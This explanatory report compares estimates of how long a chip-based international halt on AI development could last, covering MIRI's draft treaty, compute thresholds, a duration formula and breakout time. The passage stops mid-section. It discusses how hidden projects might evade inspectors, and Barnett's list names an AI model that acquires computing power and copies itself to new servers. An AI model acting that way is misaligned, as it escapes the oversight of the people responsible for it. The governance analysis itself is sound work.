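# How long a halt on AI development enforced through control of chips could hold: the estimates compared

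## What a chip-based halt on AI is, and what it means for one to hold

A chip-based halt on AI development is a proposed international agreement in which governments would stop developers from training more capable AI systems by controlling the computer chips that training needs. No government has signed one. Researchers and campaign groups have published designs, and *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight that spell out how inspectors would check compliance. People who study these designs estimate that a halt could last anywhere from a few years to several decades. Their estimates differ partly because they disagree about facts, such as how quickly researchers find ways to train AI with less computing power, and partly because they measure different things under the same name.

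### Why the control falls on training

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT is a very large set of numbers, called its weights. Developers produce the weights by training, in which computers process huge amounts of text and other data and adjust the numbers step by step until the model performs well. The size of a training run is usually measured by the total number of arithmetic operations it uses, counted in FLOP (one FLOP is one operation). Computing power in general is called "compute". According to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), the compute used to train notable models has doubled about every six months, growing by a factor of 350 million in thirteen years. Developers kept paying for more compute because larger runs reliably produced more capable systems.

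Training runs near the frontier need thousands of specialised chips, and few firms make those chips or the machines used to produce them. The American company Nvidia designs most of the chips, and TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all of the advanced processors. Three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) produce the fast memory that the chips use, and the Dutch company ASML alone builds the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Sastry and colleagues give four reasons why compute is easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI: authorities can detect it, they can withhold it, they can count it, and few firms supply it. Training data, algorithms and finished models are much harder to control because anyone who has them can copy them.

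A company that serves millions of users needs a great deal of compute, but a single copy of a finished model runs on a few chips. Sastry and colleagues note that once a developer publishes the weights, many individuals can download the model and run it themselves. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, therefore treat control of training separately from control of inference, which is the running of a finished model. They argue that if someone has already trained a dangerous system, limits on training lose much of their relevance and authorities have to control inference instead. A dangerous system here is an AI that could cause a catastrophe itself, or do the research that leads to one that could. A halt that works by capping training has to start before such a system exists, and any estimate of how long the halt could last assumes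 that it does.

### The draft agreement of November 2025

Only one of the eight designs that Koopmanschap and Barten compare includes chip consolidation, which means moving AI chips into registered sites where inspectors can check their use. That design comes from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote it as a full treaty text with commentary, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, and they want to postpone it until someone can build it safely, which they think could take decades. The United States and China would lead the agreement and other countries would join.

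The core of the draft is a compute threshold, a legal limit on the total FLOP that a training run may use. There are several such limits:

| Size of run | Rule | For scale |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval needed | 16 H100 chips get there in about a week |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report; written approval from US and Chinese inspectors on site; approved methods only | 16 H100 chips need two years to reach the top of this band |
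| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned | DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3×10^24 |
| Above 10^23 FLOP of further training on an existing model | Banned | 50 to 100 existing models had passed 10^24 by mid-2025 |

The ceiling is deliberately low. Several companies had passed it before the draft appeared, and MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement counts about 30 models above 10^25 FLOP as of 2025. MIRI defends the level as cautious, given that nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system takes.

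An inspector cannot see a FLOP total from outside, so the draft also limits the chips. It measures them in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing speed. Any group of chips with more computing speed or more memory than 16 H100s would have to be kept at a declared site. Governments would have 120 days to find and register all such groups, and would update the register at least every 90 days. Large data centres could stay where they are, under their present owners, with monitoring added. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips and use them remotely.

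The two kinds of limit work together. An H100 can do about 2×10^15 low-precision operations a second. Scher and colleagues assume that a training run uses half of this, so 16 chips would do 1.6×10^16 a second. At that rate, 10^22 FLOP takes 7.3 days and 10^24 takes two years. Someone with a small undeclared cluster could therefore reach the monitored range quickly, but reaching the banned range would be impractical. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few private individuals.

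Inside the declared sites, inspectors would monitor the chips with cameras and measure their power use and network traffic, and operators would have to switch off any hardware whose use the inspectors could not verify. Chip factories could keep operating only where the authority could track each new chip from fabrication to installation. Countries outside the agreement would normally get no AI chips. The draft also restricts research on making general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train, on spreading a training run over many small sites, and on designing better AI chips. Research on particular applications such as medical diagnosis would remain legal.

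Three things would weaken the cap over time. Training becomes more efficient, so the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by about two-thirds each year on the historical trend that Scher and colleagues use. Chips improve, so the computing speed a dollar buys doubles roughly every two to two and a half years, according to figures that Sastry and colleagues cite. And some chips stay outside control, because owners can hide them and smugglers have probably already carried between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, by the MIRI team's estimate.

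The agreement restricts research mainly because training methods keep getting more efficient. Its technical body could lower the thresholds as methods improved, and in an urgent case its director could lower them immediately for thirty days, but lower thresholds would mean finding smaller clusters. Scher and colleagues reason that if efficiency kept improving threefold a year, the size of cluster that needs monitoring would have to shrink threefold a year to give the same assurance. Sixteen chips would become about five after one year, two after two years, and less than one H100 after three. The proposal does leave some margin, because it sets the ceiling below the level at which they expect current methods to become dangerous. Still, it seems that the chip rules alone would not last long if efficiency kept improving at its historical rate, and that a long halt on this design depends on slowing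 the research.

### Duration, delay and breakout time

A halt holds until some actor outside its control can gather enough compute to train a dangerous AI system. Its duration is the number of years from its start to that point.

Koopmanschap and Barten ask how small an illegal project can become before inspectors and intelligence services can no longer find it. In a post about their paper, *Is a pause enforceable?*, they estimate roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, so a halt seems enforceable as long as a dangerous run needs more chips than that. At the MIRI team's assumed rate, 10,000 H100s do about 3×10^26 FLOP in a year. The 10,000-chip estimate assumes that nobody is actively hiding the site. With concealment, authorities would miss larger projects too, and the halt would fail earlier.

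The delay is how much later a capability arrives with a halt than without one. It is shorter than the halt's duration because AI developers would have needed some time to build a dangerous system even without a halt.

Breakout time is how long an actor would need to reach a dangerous AI system after starting to break the rules. The idea comes from nuclear diplomacy, where negotiators of the 2015 agreement with Iran aimed to keep the country at least a year away from a bomb. Breakout time describes how much warning other governments would have at a given moment, and it can change from year to year during the halt.

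An invented case shows how much duration, delay and breakout time can differ. Suppose that a halt begins in January 2028, and that without it a company would have trained a dangerous system by January 2031. A state project that stays hidden from the first day trains one by January 2040, so the halt's duration is twelve years and the delay is nine. Suppose also that one member state has a million chips in monitored sites, and that in January 2035 it could expel the inspectors and finish a dangerous system in eighteen months, which is its breakout time. If it does this and nobody stops it, the halt ends in the middle of 2036, after eight and a half years, and the delay is five and a half years.

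Three people could therefore put this halt at twelve years, nine years or eighteen months while agreeing on all the facts. The gap between the halt's duration and the delay it causes also depends on how long developers would have needed without it, a forecast unrelated to chips. Someone who thinks they would have needed ten years would credit the same twelve-year halt with a delay of only two.

Published figures differ in whether they measure how long a halt delays AI or how long it could hold. In *AI 2040*, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, action by the American and Chinese governments delays the arrival of superintelligence by ten years, from 2030 to 2040. How long the deal in the scenario could have kept a hidden project from succeeding needs a separate calculation.

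Breakout time depends heavily on what a halt leaves in place. Scher and colleagues considered having governments scrap existing chips and the factories that make them, after which a rule-breaking country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against it, mainly to keep today's AI services running, and they rely on verification and the threat of enforcement to make up for the shorter warning time. *AI Breakout Time*, a forum post of September 2026, proposes a halt that keeps every actor at least two to three years from a dangerous system. Its author hopes this margin will leave at least one year if the estimate turns out to be wrong. The author argues that existing models matter as well as chips, because a capable model speeds up work on its successor, and would therefore have companies destroy the weights of GPT-6, OpenAI's latest flagship model. The post does not calculate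 current breakout time, and its author concedes that the one-year floor is somewhat arbitrary. But the argument that permitted models can shorten breakout time is a good one, and a limit on training compute does not address the models that already exist.

### Whose success ends a halt

When a halt would end also depends on which actor one has in mind. The MIRI team names two threats in particular: countries outside the agreement, and covert state projects in countries that have signed it. They give two rough estimates to show why membership matters. If the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China paused together without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next closest actor would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. These are times to reach the present frontier, and the team adds that nobody knows how far that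 is from superintelligence.

If the whole world joins the agreement, the actors who might break it are a state's covert project, a small firm and a hobbyist, and they differ mostly in how many chips they could gather. To continue the invented case, suppose the state project has 100,000 H100-equivalents, the firm 1,000 and the hobbyist 16, and that all three know the same methods and train for the same length of time. If the compute needed for a dangerous system falls threefold a year, an actor with a tenth of the chips succeeds about two years later. The state would then succeed in 2040, the firm in 2044 and the hobbyist in 2048. If the requirement fell threefold only every two years, the gaps would double, to about eight years between the state and the firm and sixteen between the state and the hobbyist. It therefore matters more which actor an estimate refers to when a halt is effective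 at slowing research.

Under the definition above, the earliest date counts, and it will usually be the state's. An analyst who expects governments to find and stop covert projects may reasonably use the firm's or the hobbyist's date instead and estimate a much longer halt. The MIRI draft gives some support for this, since it allows sanctions against a country that tries to build superintelligence and, as a last resort, narrow military strikes on the facilities. No comparable measures are available against hobbyists. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try, so more political will cannot postpone the hobbyist's date.

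A halt can also end while nobody is close to a dangerous system. The United States and China each have to believe that the other has declared all its chips, and the MIRI team warns that suspicion of a secret project alone could end the agreement. A member could also leave on twelve months' notice. The date on which a hidden project could succeed is therefore the latest that a halt could end, and governments may give up well before then.

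## Calculating how long a halt lasts

How soon an uncontrolled actor could train a dangerous system depends on how far it starts below the compute it needs and how quickly it closes that gap. A short formula combines the two.

### The formula

Let D be the FLOP that a dangerous training run needs on the day the halt begins, and let U be the FLOP that the uncontrolled actor can spend on one run that day. Let e, h and b be the yearly growth factors of training efficiency, price-performance (the computing speed that a dollar buys) and the actor's budget. A factor of 1.06 means growth of 6% a year. Here e is a variable, not the mathematical constant.

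After t years a dangerous run needs only D / e^t FLOP, while the actor can spend U × (h × b)^t. The halt stops holding when these two amounts are equal, which happens when

(e × h × b)^t = D / U

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

duration = ln(D/U) / ln(e × h × b)

For example, if D/U is 1,000, the actor starts with a thousandth of the compute it needs. This ratio is illustrative, not an estimate. If training efficiency triples every year and nothing else changes, the halt lasts ln(1,000) / ln(3) = 6.91 / 1.10, or 6.3 years.

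*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) reports published estimates of efficiency growth ranging from threefold to sixtyfold a year. The same halt would hold for 2.3 years at twentyfold growth and 1.7 years at sixtyfold. People who expect a much longer halt think a halt would slow growth in efficiency, price-performance and the budget. If these grew by 50%, 6% and 3% a year respectively, the combined growth factor would be 1.5 × 1.06 × 1.03 = 1.64, and the halt would hold for 14 years.

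| Combined growth per year | D/U = 10 | D/U = 100 | D/U = 1,000 | D/U = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.64× | 4.7 years | 9.3 years | 14.0 years | 18.7 years |
| 3× | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 6.3 years | 8.4 years |
| 20× | 0.8 years | 1.5 years | 2.3 years | 3.1 years |
| 60× | 0.6 years | 1.1 years | 1.7 years | 2.2 years |

Each tenfold increase in D/U lengthens the halt by the same number of years, which depends on the growth rate. In the thousandfold example, raising growth from twentyfold to sixtyfold a year shortens the halt by about seven months, whereas lowering it from threefold to 1.64-fold lengthens the halt by nearly eight years. For anyone hoping for a long halt, whether a halt would slow growth to something like 50% a year therefore matters more than which of the high estimates is right.

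The factors h and b apply only to an actor that can keep buying chips. If the authorities track every new chip, a hidden project may have only the chips it started with. Both factors are then 1, and the 14-year halt becomes a 17-year one. If a tenth of those chips also fail each year, the halt would last 23 years. With efficiency growing threefold a year, the same losses would add only about eight months.

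D is measured on the day the halt begins, so waiting to start reduces it. MIRI roughly imagined its agreement taking effect one to two years after it published the draft. If efficiency tripled each year, each year of waiting would divide D by three. If the halt then lowered the combined rate to 1.64, one year of waiting would shorten the halt by 2.2 years, and by more if uncontrolled actors spent that year collecting chips.

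### How the starting stock can outweigh every rate

The thousandfold gap in the example is too large for some actors. By MIRI's figure, 16 H100s need 730 days to perform 10^24 FLOP, so one H100 performs about 3.1×10^22 FLOP in a year. A hidden state project with 500,000 H100-equivalents, roughly the size the AI Futures Project considers for a Chinese project in its scenario, would perform about 1.6×10^28 FLOP in a year.

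If a dangerous run needs 10^27 FLOP, D/U is 0.064 and its logarithm is negative. The growth rates no longer matter, because the project starts with sixteen times the compute it needs and could finish the run in a little over three weeks. The halt would then hold only if inspectors or intelligence services found the chips and governments acted on what they found.

At a D of 10^27, the gap would be a thousandfold only for an actor with 32 H100s running for a year. For the 500,000-chip project, it would be a thousandfold only if D were about 1.6×10^31. If D were 10^30, the project's gap would be 64-fold, and the halt would hold for 3.8 years at threefold annual growth or 8.4 years at the slow rates.

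MIRI describes its ceiling of 10^24 FLOP as a gamble that no one can train a superintelligence below it with the methods and data that exist when the agreement starts. Two people who put D at 10^27 and 10^30 will disagree about how long a halt would hold against a large hidden project, even if they agree closely about the trends.

Barnett makes the related point that the size of a possible training run depends on the absolute number of chips the authorities miss. They might well track a very large share of the world's AI computing power, since most of it sits in a few large data centres. But if the world had 20 million H100-equivalents and the authorities missed 1%, a single actor with all 200,000 missing chips could perform about 6×10^27 FLOP in a year.

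These chips could be spread over many sites. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider a run that needs 100,000 H100s and split it between twenty sites of 5,000. They suppose this might cost 30% more than a run at a single site, which a government bent on breaking an agreement could easily afford. In the formula, a 30% penalty divides U by 1.3, which delays the actor by about three months at threefold growth and six months at the slow rates. Splitting up the chips therefore seems likely to delay a state only briefly while making each site much harder to find.

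Size also makes an actor easier to detect. MIRI notes that 100,000 chips performing a 10^26 FLOP run are much more noticeable than 1,000 chips performing a 10^24 FLOP run. The formula leaves out detection, and the actor it predicts will succeed first is often the one that governments have the best chance of finding.

### The chance that governments give up first

The formula gives only a technical limit. The simplest way to add the risk of political collapse is to assume a constant chance of it each year. If that chance is 5%, the probability that the agreement survives t years is 0.95^t. The median life of the agreement is then 13.5 years, and the probability of reaching year 14 is 49%.

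An agreement with a technical limit of 14 years would then last about ten years on average, and one with a limit of 6.3 years would last about 5.4. Political risk therefore shortens a halt much more if the halt has succeeded in slowing research, because there are more years in which the agreement could collapse.

The 5% yearly chance of collapse is an assumption, and precedents don't narrow it much. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post on the AI Futures Project's proposed US–China deal, the biggest risk of moving slowly is that the deal falls apart. The post cites the START and New START treaties on nuclear arms, which together lasted a few decades, and the nuclear agreement with Iran, which barely lasted two years. A median life of thirty years corresponds to a yearly chance of about 2%, and a median life of two years to about 29%.

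The chance may not be constant either. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival countries that pause frontier development while both keep installing more chips. One country starts six months behind. If it secretly resumed development at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to reach the level at which the leader had stopped. Compute doubles every six months in the model, so if the country resumed at month 24, it would need only 5.74 months. As the pause goes on, the leader therefore has less time to respond and must pay for more monitoring to deter cheating.

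Once the catch-up time drops below 6.89 months, the necessary monitoring costs more than a country gains from the agreement. In Gan's example, this happens after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring delays that point to 31.8 months, and doubling it makes the agreement not worth having even at the start.

Gan assumes the national payoffs and describes the numbers as illustrative, so the 18.9 months is not a forecast. Governments might also keep to an agreement for some time after it no longer served their interests. Still, the mechanism is a reason to expect the yearly chance of collapse to rise during a pause if compute keeps growing. In this model, a halt that also stopped the supply of new chips would remove the cause of the shrinking response time.

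### Published models of the same kind

The published work closest to the formula is *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* by Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023). They treat an AI model's performance as the result of two conversions, in which hardware turns money into FLOP and algorithms turn FLOP into performance. Both conversions improve every year, so the money needed for a given performance falls, which they call the access effect. In their illustration, a large investor reaches a capability first, a medium-sized company later and an individual last. They do not calculate the dates, and they describe an open market in which the large investors keep developing AI.

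For simplicity, they assume that every actor benefits equally from improvements in efficiency and has only the capabilities of the models it trains itself. The formula above needs both assumptions too, in some form. They also hold each actor's spending constant, which amounts to setting b to 1.

Their historical examples allow a rough check on multiplying efficiency by price-performance. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of at least 3.8-fold a year. They also cite separate estimates that the price-performance of AI chips doubles about every two years and that the compute needed for image recognition halves every nine months. Multiplied together, these imply a fall of 3.6-fold a year, which is reasonably close. A thousandfold gap would close in a little over five years at either rate. However, the examples date from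 years of unrestricted research and measure the cost of repeating a result already achieved. A hidden project trying to build something new would probably find it harder.

Scher and Thiergart estimate that price-performance grows about 1.3-fold a year. If efficiency also grows threefold a year, an actor free to buy new chips would gain 3.9-fold a year and close the thousandfold gap in 5.1 years, instead of the 6.3 years it would take with efficiency growth alone.

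### What steady growth leaves out

Progress may come in jumps. Scher and colleagues point out that a steady threefold improvement in efficiency every year would give plenty of warning that their agreement was becoming unstable, whereas a new approach to building AI could arrive with little warning and need far less compute. In the formula, a single discovery that cuts D a hundredfold removes 4.2 years from a halt with threefold growth and 9.3 years from one with the slow rates. If it came in the first year of the 14-year halt, it would shorten the halt to less than five years.

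Improvements do not reach every actor, which would make a halt last longer. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing of the kind for GPT-4 in 2023. Methods now spread mostly when employees change companies, when someone leaks them or when another developer finds them independently. During a halt, even fewer might spread. In Gan's model, the country that is behind gets 81% of its initial progress from the leader's advances, and it loses this source of progress as it catches up with a leader that has stopped.

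Barnett adds that few people can advance the frontier, so a government might struggle to recruit them into a secret programme without anyone noticing. If a hidden project's efficiency grew 1.73-fold a year, which is half of a threefold yearly improvement on a logarithmic scale, the 6.3-year halt would last 12.6 years. Leaks would undo some of that extra time. *AI Breakout Time* considers a case in which someone illicitly develops a more efficient method and publishes it. Every actor then has it at once, and the authority has to tighten its limits.

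A halt on compute may also slow research itself, since researchers need chips to test their ideas. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models this with a standard economic equation in which dA/dt is proportional to A^(1−β) × E^λ, where A is the level of training efficiency, E is the compute spent on experiments, and β and λ are positive numbers. The larger β is, the faster new ideas become harder to find. If E stops growing, the yearly growth factor of efficiency falls over time instead of staying at e. If efficiency were growing threefold a year when E stopped growing, a thousandfold improvement would take about 14 years with a β of 0.2 and about 56 years with a β of 0.5. These values of β are illustrations, not estimates, but the difference shows that the length of a halt depends heavily on how research responds to frozen compute.

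AI systems that do research would push the rate up. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* reports simulations of what happens once AI can fully automate AI research, with compute held constant. In one outcome it considers likely, six years of ordinary software progress happen in one year. At the ordinary rate of threefold a year, that is a 729-fold improvement, which would close most of the thousandfold gap. Forethought warns against trusting the exact numbers, and a hidden project with few chips might see a much smaller speed-up.

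An AI that could automate the research would already count as a dangerous system under the definition used here, so the halt would have failed before this acceleration began. Permitted models that do part of the research would raise e for a hidden project from the first day of the halt.

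## The view that a halt could hold for decades

Scher and colleagues at MIRI make the fullest case for a long halt. They argue that governments could keep anyone from building superintelligence for a very long time if they controlled both chips and research and began early enough. Their report gives "decades" as a target and does not forecast how many years a halt would last.

### Where the word "decades" comes from

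Scher and colleagues write that a halt might be needed for "potentially decades", which is their estimate of how long the safety work might take. They think that alignment, the problem of making an AI reliably pursue the goals its developers intend, is probably hard, and they say nobody knows how hard. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short. They therefore prefer an agreement that leaders can end early to one that expires before the work is finished. Their proposed agreement has no end date and provides for a review conference every three years.

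They are more guarded about how long the controls would work. In November 2025 they called the proposal "technically sufficient to forestall the development of ASI [superintelligence] if implemented today", but added that advances in AI could weaken it. They want the agreement to last as long as the world needs it, but concede that this "may not be practical". They write of their verification and enforcement measures that "it's hard to predict how successful they will be". They also expect that leaders may one day have to weigh the danger of a covert project succeeding despite the agreement against the danger of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

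### Why the controls might hold

The argument starts with chips because they are physical objects that need a lot of power. One H100 draws 700 watts, about as much as an average American home, so 10,000 of them draw seven megawatts before cooling. Satellites can usually pick out a site of that size. Scher and colleagues propose that authorities start monitoring clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by the tenth day and those above 100 by the hundredth. A few large sites hold most of the world's AI chips, so most of the stock would come under control quickly. Clusters below 100 chips would take much longer to find. The treaty text gives governments 120 days to register everything, but the timetable in the appendix allows two years for clusters of 16 to 100.

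New chips should be easier to follow. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk given three months before the draft appeared, Scher (2025) estimated that about three factories make all the main processors for AI chips, so inspectors could track whatever leaves them. He called the number speculative. MIRI adds, in a post about countries outside the agreement, that chips break down with use. A country's stock would shrink if it could not buy replacements, and the share of the world's AI hardware under monitoring should rise as the halt goes on.

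The case also relies on how few people can advance the field. Scher and colleagues counted 2,708 contributors listed in the technical publications of six AI developers. They guess that the top companies employ about 5,000 technical staff in total, and that hundreds of people are critical to frontier models. They cite David Luan, who headed an Amazon research lab and said he would trust fewer than 150 people with a giant budget of compute. Governments could interview such people, track where they work and place auditors in former AI companies. They could also pay the researchers to do other work, as an international centre founded in 1994 did for nuclear scientists from the former Soviet Union.

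The research ban matters most for how long a halt lasts. If the ban worked completely and hidden projects could buy no chips, the gap between the compute they have and the compute they need would never close. It would widen as their chips wore out, and the formula for duration would give no end date. This is the strongest reason to think a halt could last several decades, but it holds only if every hidden project starts with too little compute.

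The MIRI team does not expect a perfect ban. It proposes that a technical body test the models trained under the agreement, partly because there may be progress "that cannot be effectively stopped". For example, someone might find a new way of prompting an old model that makes it much better at a dangerous task. Progress can also come in large steps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed for training 7.2-fold, which equals roughly two years of ordinary progress.

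### How fast progress would continue

There are few numbers for a halt that mostly works. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, assumes that software would improve by 50% a year and hardware by 6%, and that investment would grow by 3% a year. He based these rates on correspondence with the colleagues at MIRI who wrote the draft agreement. He writes that they intend to stop progress in algorithms and hardware completely, but that a partial reduction is more realistic.

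These are the slow rates used in the previous section's calculations. Rahman gives no measurements to support them, and nobody has observed research under a ban of this kind. They seem best read as what supporters of the agreement would consider a realistic success.

Even at these rates, it is hard to reach an estimate of several decades. An actor that starts with a ten-thousandth of the compute it needs, and can keep buying chips, closes the gap in 18.7 years. A halt lasts longer against a project limited to the chips it hid at the start, since only the 50% growth in software then helps it. The table below applies the formula to this case, assuming a one-year training run and illustrative requirements of 10^27 and 10^30 FLOP for a dangerous system. The second column gives the MIRI team's judgement of how hard it would be to find a data centre of that size.

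| Hidden H100s | Finding them | Halt holds if a dangerous run needs 10^27 FLOP | Halt holds if it needs 10^30 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easy | No time at all | 14.2 years |
| 10,000 | Probably fairly easy | 2.9 years | 19.9 years |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 8.5 years | 25.6 years |
| 100 | Quite difficult below this size | 14.2 years | 31.3 years |

A halt would therefore last twenty years or more only if research slowed until efficiency grew by about 50% a year, a dangerous system needed far more than 10^27 FLOP, and inspectors found nearly every site with 10,000 chips or more. If efficiency kept tripling every year, every figure in the table would shrink by a factor of 2.7, and the 25.6 years would become 9.4.

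At 50% a year, another discovery as large as the transformer would take nearly five years off the halt.

### If only some countries stop

A halt without worldwide enforcement would gain much less time. The MIRI team estimates that another developer would reach the present frontier in around six months if the United States stopped alone, and probably in a couple of years if the United States and China stopped without enforcing the halt elsewhere. Scher and colleagues cite a comparison of countries by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Both estimates depend on how far apart countries were in 2025, when everyone was still developing AI freely, and they could change quickly.

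According to MIRI, a long halt is possible even if some countries refuse to join, as long as the members control chipmaking and use that control. Members would refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking machines to outsiders, forbid their own citizens to fund, teach or supervise banned research abroad, and offer supervised computing to countries that joined. MIRI concedes that an outsider with little compute might still cancel the coalition's advantage by finding better algorithms, but expects this to take "many years".

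That expectation comes without a calculation, and the formula only partly supports it. An outsider with 1,000 H100s, whose researchers are under no ban and improve efficiency threefold a year, would reach 10^27 FLOP in 3.2 years and 10^30 in 9.4. A small country cut off from foreign experts would probably be slower, but MIRI itself warns that a few leading researchers moving there could make a large difference.

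An outsider could also end the halt well before its own AI effort succeeded. If members learned it was racing and doubted they could stop it, some might leave the agreement and race as well.

### Keeping the chips or scrapping them

The draft lets chips keep running under supervision, which shortens breakout time. At the rate used in the table, a country with a million H100s in declared sites could perform 10^27 FLOP in about twelve days after expelling the inspectors. Preparing the run would take longer, but the hardware would be ready. The MIRI team estimates that scrapping the chips and the factories that make them might stretch breakout time to a decade or more.

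Scher and colleagues kept the chips to preserve today's AI services and because access to supervised chips gives countries a reason to join. The draft contains some measures against a sudden breakout. The governing council, initially the United States and China, could cap yearly chip production. Sales of chipmaking equipment would face stricter rules than sales of chips, since chips typically last only a few years while a factory can supply a country for many. A country that withdrew would have to give up or disable its large clusters during the twelve months' notice.

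Two stronger measures would lengthen breakout time without giving up today's AI services. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's clusters, or new chips could require regular approval from several countries to keep working. The draft omits both and keeps to what it calls minimal deterrence.

The decade is a rough judgement that assumes the country starts with no hardware and that training methods don't improve while it rebuilds. Scrapping declared chips would protect mainly against a member that leaves openly, and would do little against a covert project that had already hidden its own chips. It therefore makes the agreement safer but doesn't necessarily lengthen the halt in the table.

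### What governments could not undo

Barnett, who also works at MIRI, asks how governments could lose the ability to halt AI at all. He describes fifteen ways and rates how easily governments could reverse each one. He calls five of them almost impossible to reverse:

- Training methods keep becoming more efficient.
- Someone finds a new approach that needs much less training compute, or developers make models dangerous by letting them run for longer on each task.
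- Someone trains a model that is catastrophically dangerous.
- Someone releases such a model.
- Someone releases a model that can operate without human help, for instance by acquiring computing power and copying itself to new servers.

The reason is clearest for models. The weights of the largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Training leaves copies on many chips, and Barnett notes that nobody can reliably prove to another state that all copies are gone. A better training method is also hard to get rid of, since researchers who know it will still know it after a ban.

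This is why he thinks that a halt of more than a few months would probably need some limits on research. After the halt begins, researchers could develop new methods that would defeat a compute cap. How soon they would do so depends on the true rate of progress, for which he cites a range of threefold to sixtyfold a year. At sixtyfold, the compute needed for a dangerous system would fall almost eightfold in six months. At threefold, the same fall would take nearly two years, and a thousandfold gap would take about six years to close. "A few months" therefore fits the fast end of his range, or a halt that begins with little margin. Both rates support limiting research if a halt is to last decades.

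Barnett also argues that there are no clear points of no return. Nobody knows how many untracked chips are too many, and nobody can tell before training a model what it will be able to do. A government might therefore start a halt too late without knowing it, so he recommends acting early.

AI systems that do research themselves may be the most pressing case. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much, so it was safer to let them keep running. A year later, Barnett wrote that companies were racing to automate AI research, and that limits on human researchers would be far less effective if the companies succeeded. The MIRI team's claim that its agreement would suffice if governments adopted it at once must be reassessed each time a more capable model appears.

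### Evidence and political will

The evidence for the case is strongest on chip production and large data centres, since few companies make the chips and the largest data centres are hard to hide. The estimate of how many researchers matter is less certain because it comes from author lists and one interview, but it is probably right to within a factor of a few for the companies it covers.

The evidence is much weaker on whether inspectors could tell what monitored chips are doing. Scher describes this research as early-stage. Security features could report what the chips run, but a state that owns the chips might tamper with them. Inspectors could slow the connections between groups of chips so that large training runs become impractical, or rerun a sample of the declared work to check it. If none of this proved reliable, the agreement would require operators to switch the chips off. That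 would make the halt more expensive, and governments might be less willing to continue it, but it wouldn't give a rule-breaker more compute.

There is no such fallback for verifying the research ban. Scher says verifying it "looks pretty hard" and calls this one of the weak points of the plan. Intelligence agencies would probably notice a large project with many researchers and chips, but Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a few people working on a different approach to AI with ordinary computers might escape notice. This is a serious problem for the view that a halt could hold for decades, because the long durations come mainly from slowing research, and the methods for checking that research has slowed are among the least developed parts of the plan.

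The remaining steps depend on political will. Governments would have to join, let rivals' inspectors into sensitive sites, punish violators and keep doing so under later leaders. Scher and colleagues say that the will does not yet exist, but they expect it to appear if leaders come to understand the danger. Scher uses past arms-control treaties to show that such rules are possible, but warns that this does not mean they will be easy to achieve. He notes that governments own nuclear weapons, whereas private companies develop AI. He also points out that the 1987 Montreal Protocol phased out chemicals with a market of around $10 billion, while Nvidia's shares alone were worth $4 trillion at the time of his talk.

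Barnett suggests that leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI companies would also be worried enough to enforce the rules on others. This is plausible for the first years of a halt but less convincing over decades, because leaders who had not made the original decision would take over, and a halt that worked would give them few disasters to worry about.

He classes refusal to accept inspections and failure to enforce the rules as reversible. Governments can reverse those decisions, but the consequences may be permanent. If governments lost interest for two years and then regained it, they could send the inspectors back, but any better training methods or dangerous models developed in the meantime would remain.

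## The view that frozen compute slows AI several times over

Supporters of a long halt want to ban research because they expect training methods to keep improving otherwise. Some modellers think limiting compute alone would slow that improvement a great deal, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. In their models, powerful AI arrives anywhere from a few years to well over a decade later if AI companies' research compute stops growing. "Freeze" below means only that compute stops growing, while companies keep their chips and research stays legal.

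### Two uses of the same chips

An AI company uses research compute to train large models and to run experiments on new training methods. More training compute directly makes the next model more capable, while more experiment compute raises training efficiency. Most models of AI progress multiply training compute by efficiency to get "effective compute", so a company that uses three times as much training compute and trains three times as efficiently has nine times the effective compute.

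Tom Davidson built an early model of this kind, which the grantmaker Open Philanthropy published. He estimated that an AI able to do all cognitive tasks would need about 10,000 times the effective compute of one able to do a fifth of them. In his median simulation, the effective compute of the largest training runs grew by that factor in three years.

If compute stops growing, the company immediately loses the gains from larger training runs. Efficiency keeps improving, but more slowly, because its growth rate in the earlier equation for research progress is proportional to E^λ / A^β. When experiment compute E stops growing, research effort (E^λ) stays constant while the difficulty of finding new ideas (A^β) keeps rising with efficiency A.

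### Stopping compute growth in the AI Futures Model

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes the AI Futures Project's model, which forecasts when AI will reach several milestones. These include superintelligence and the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

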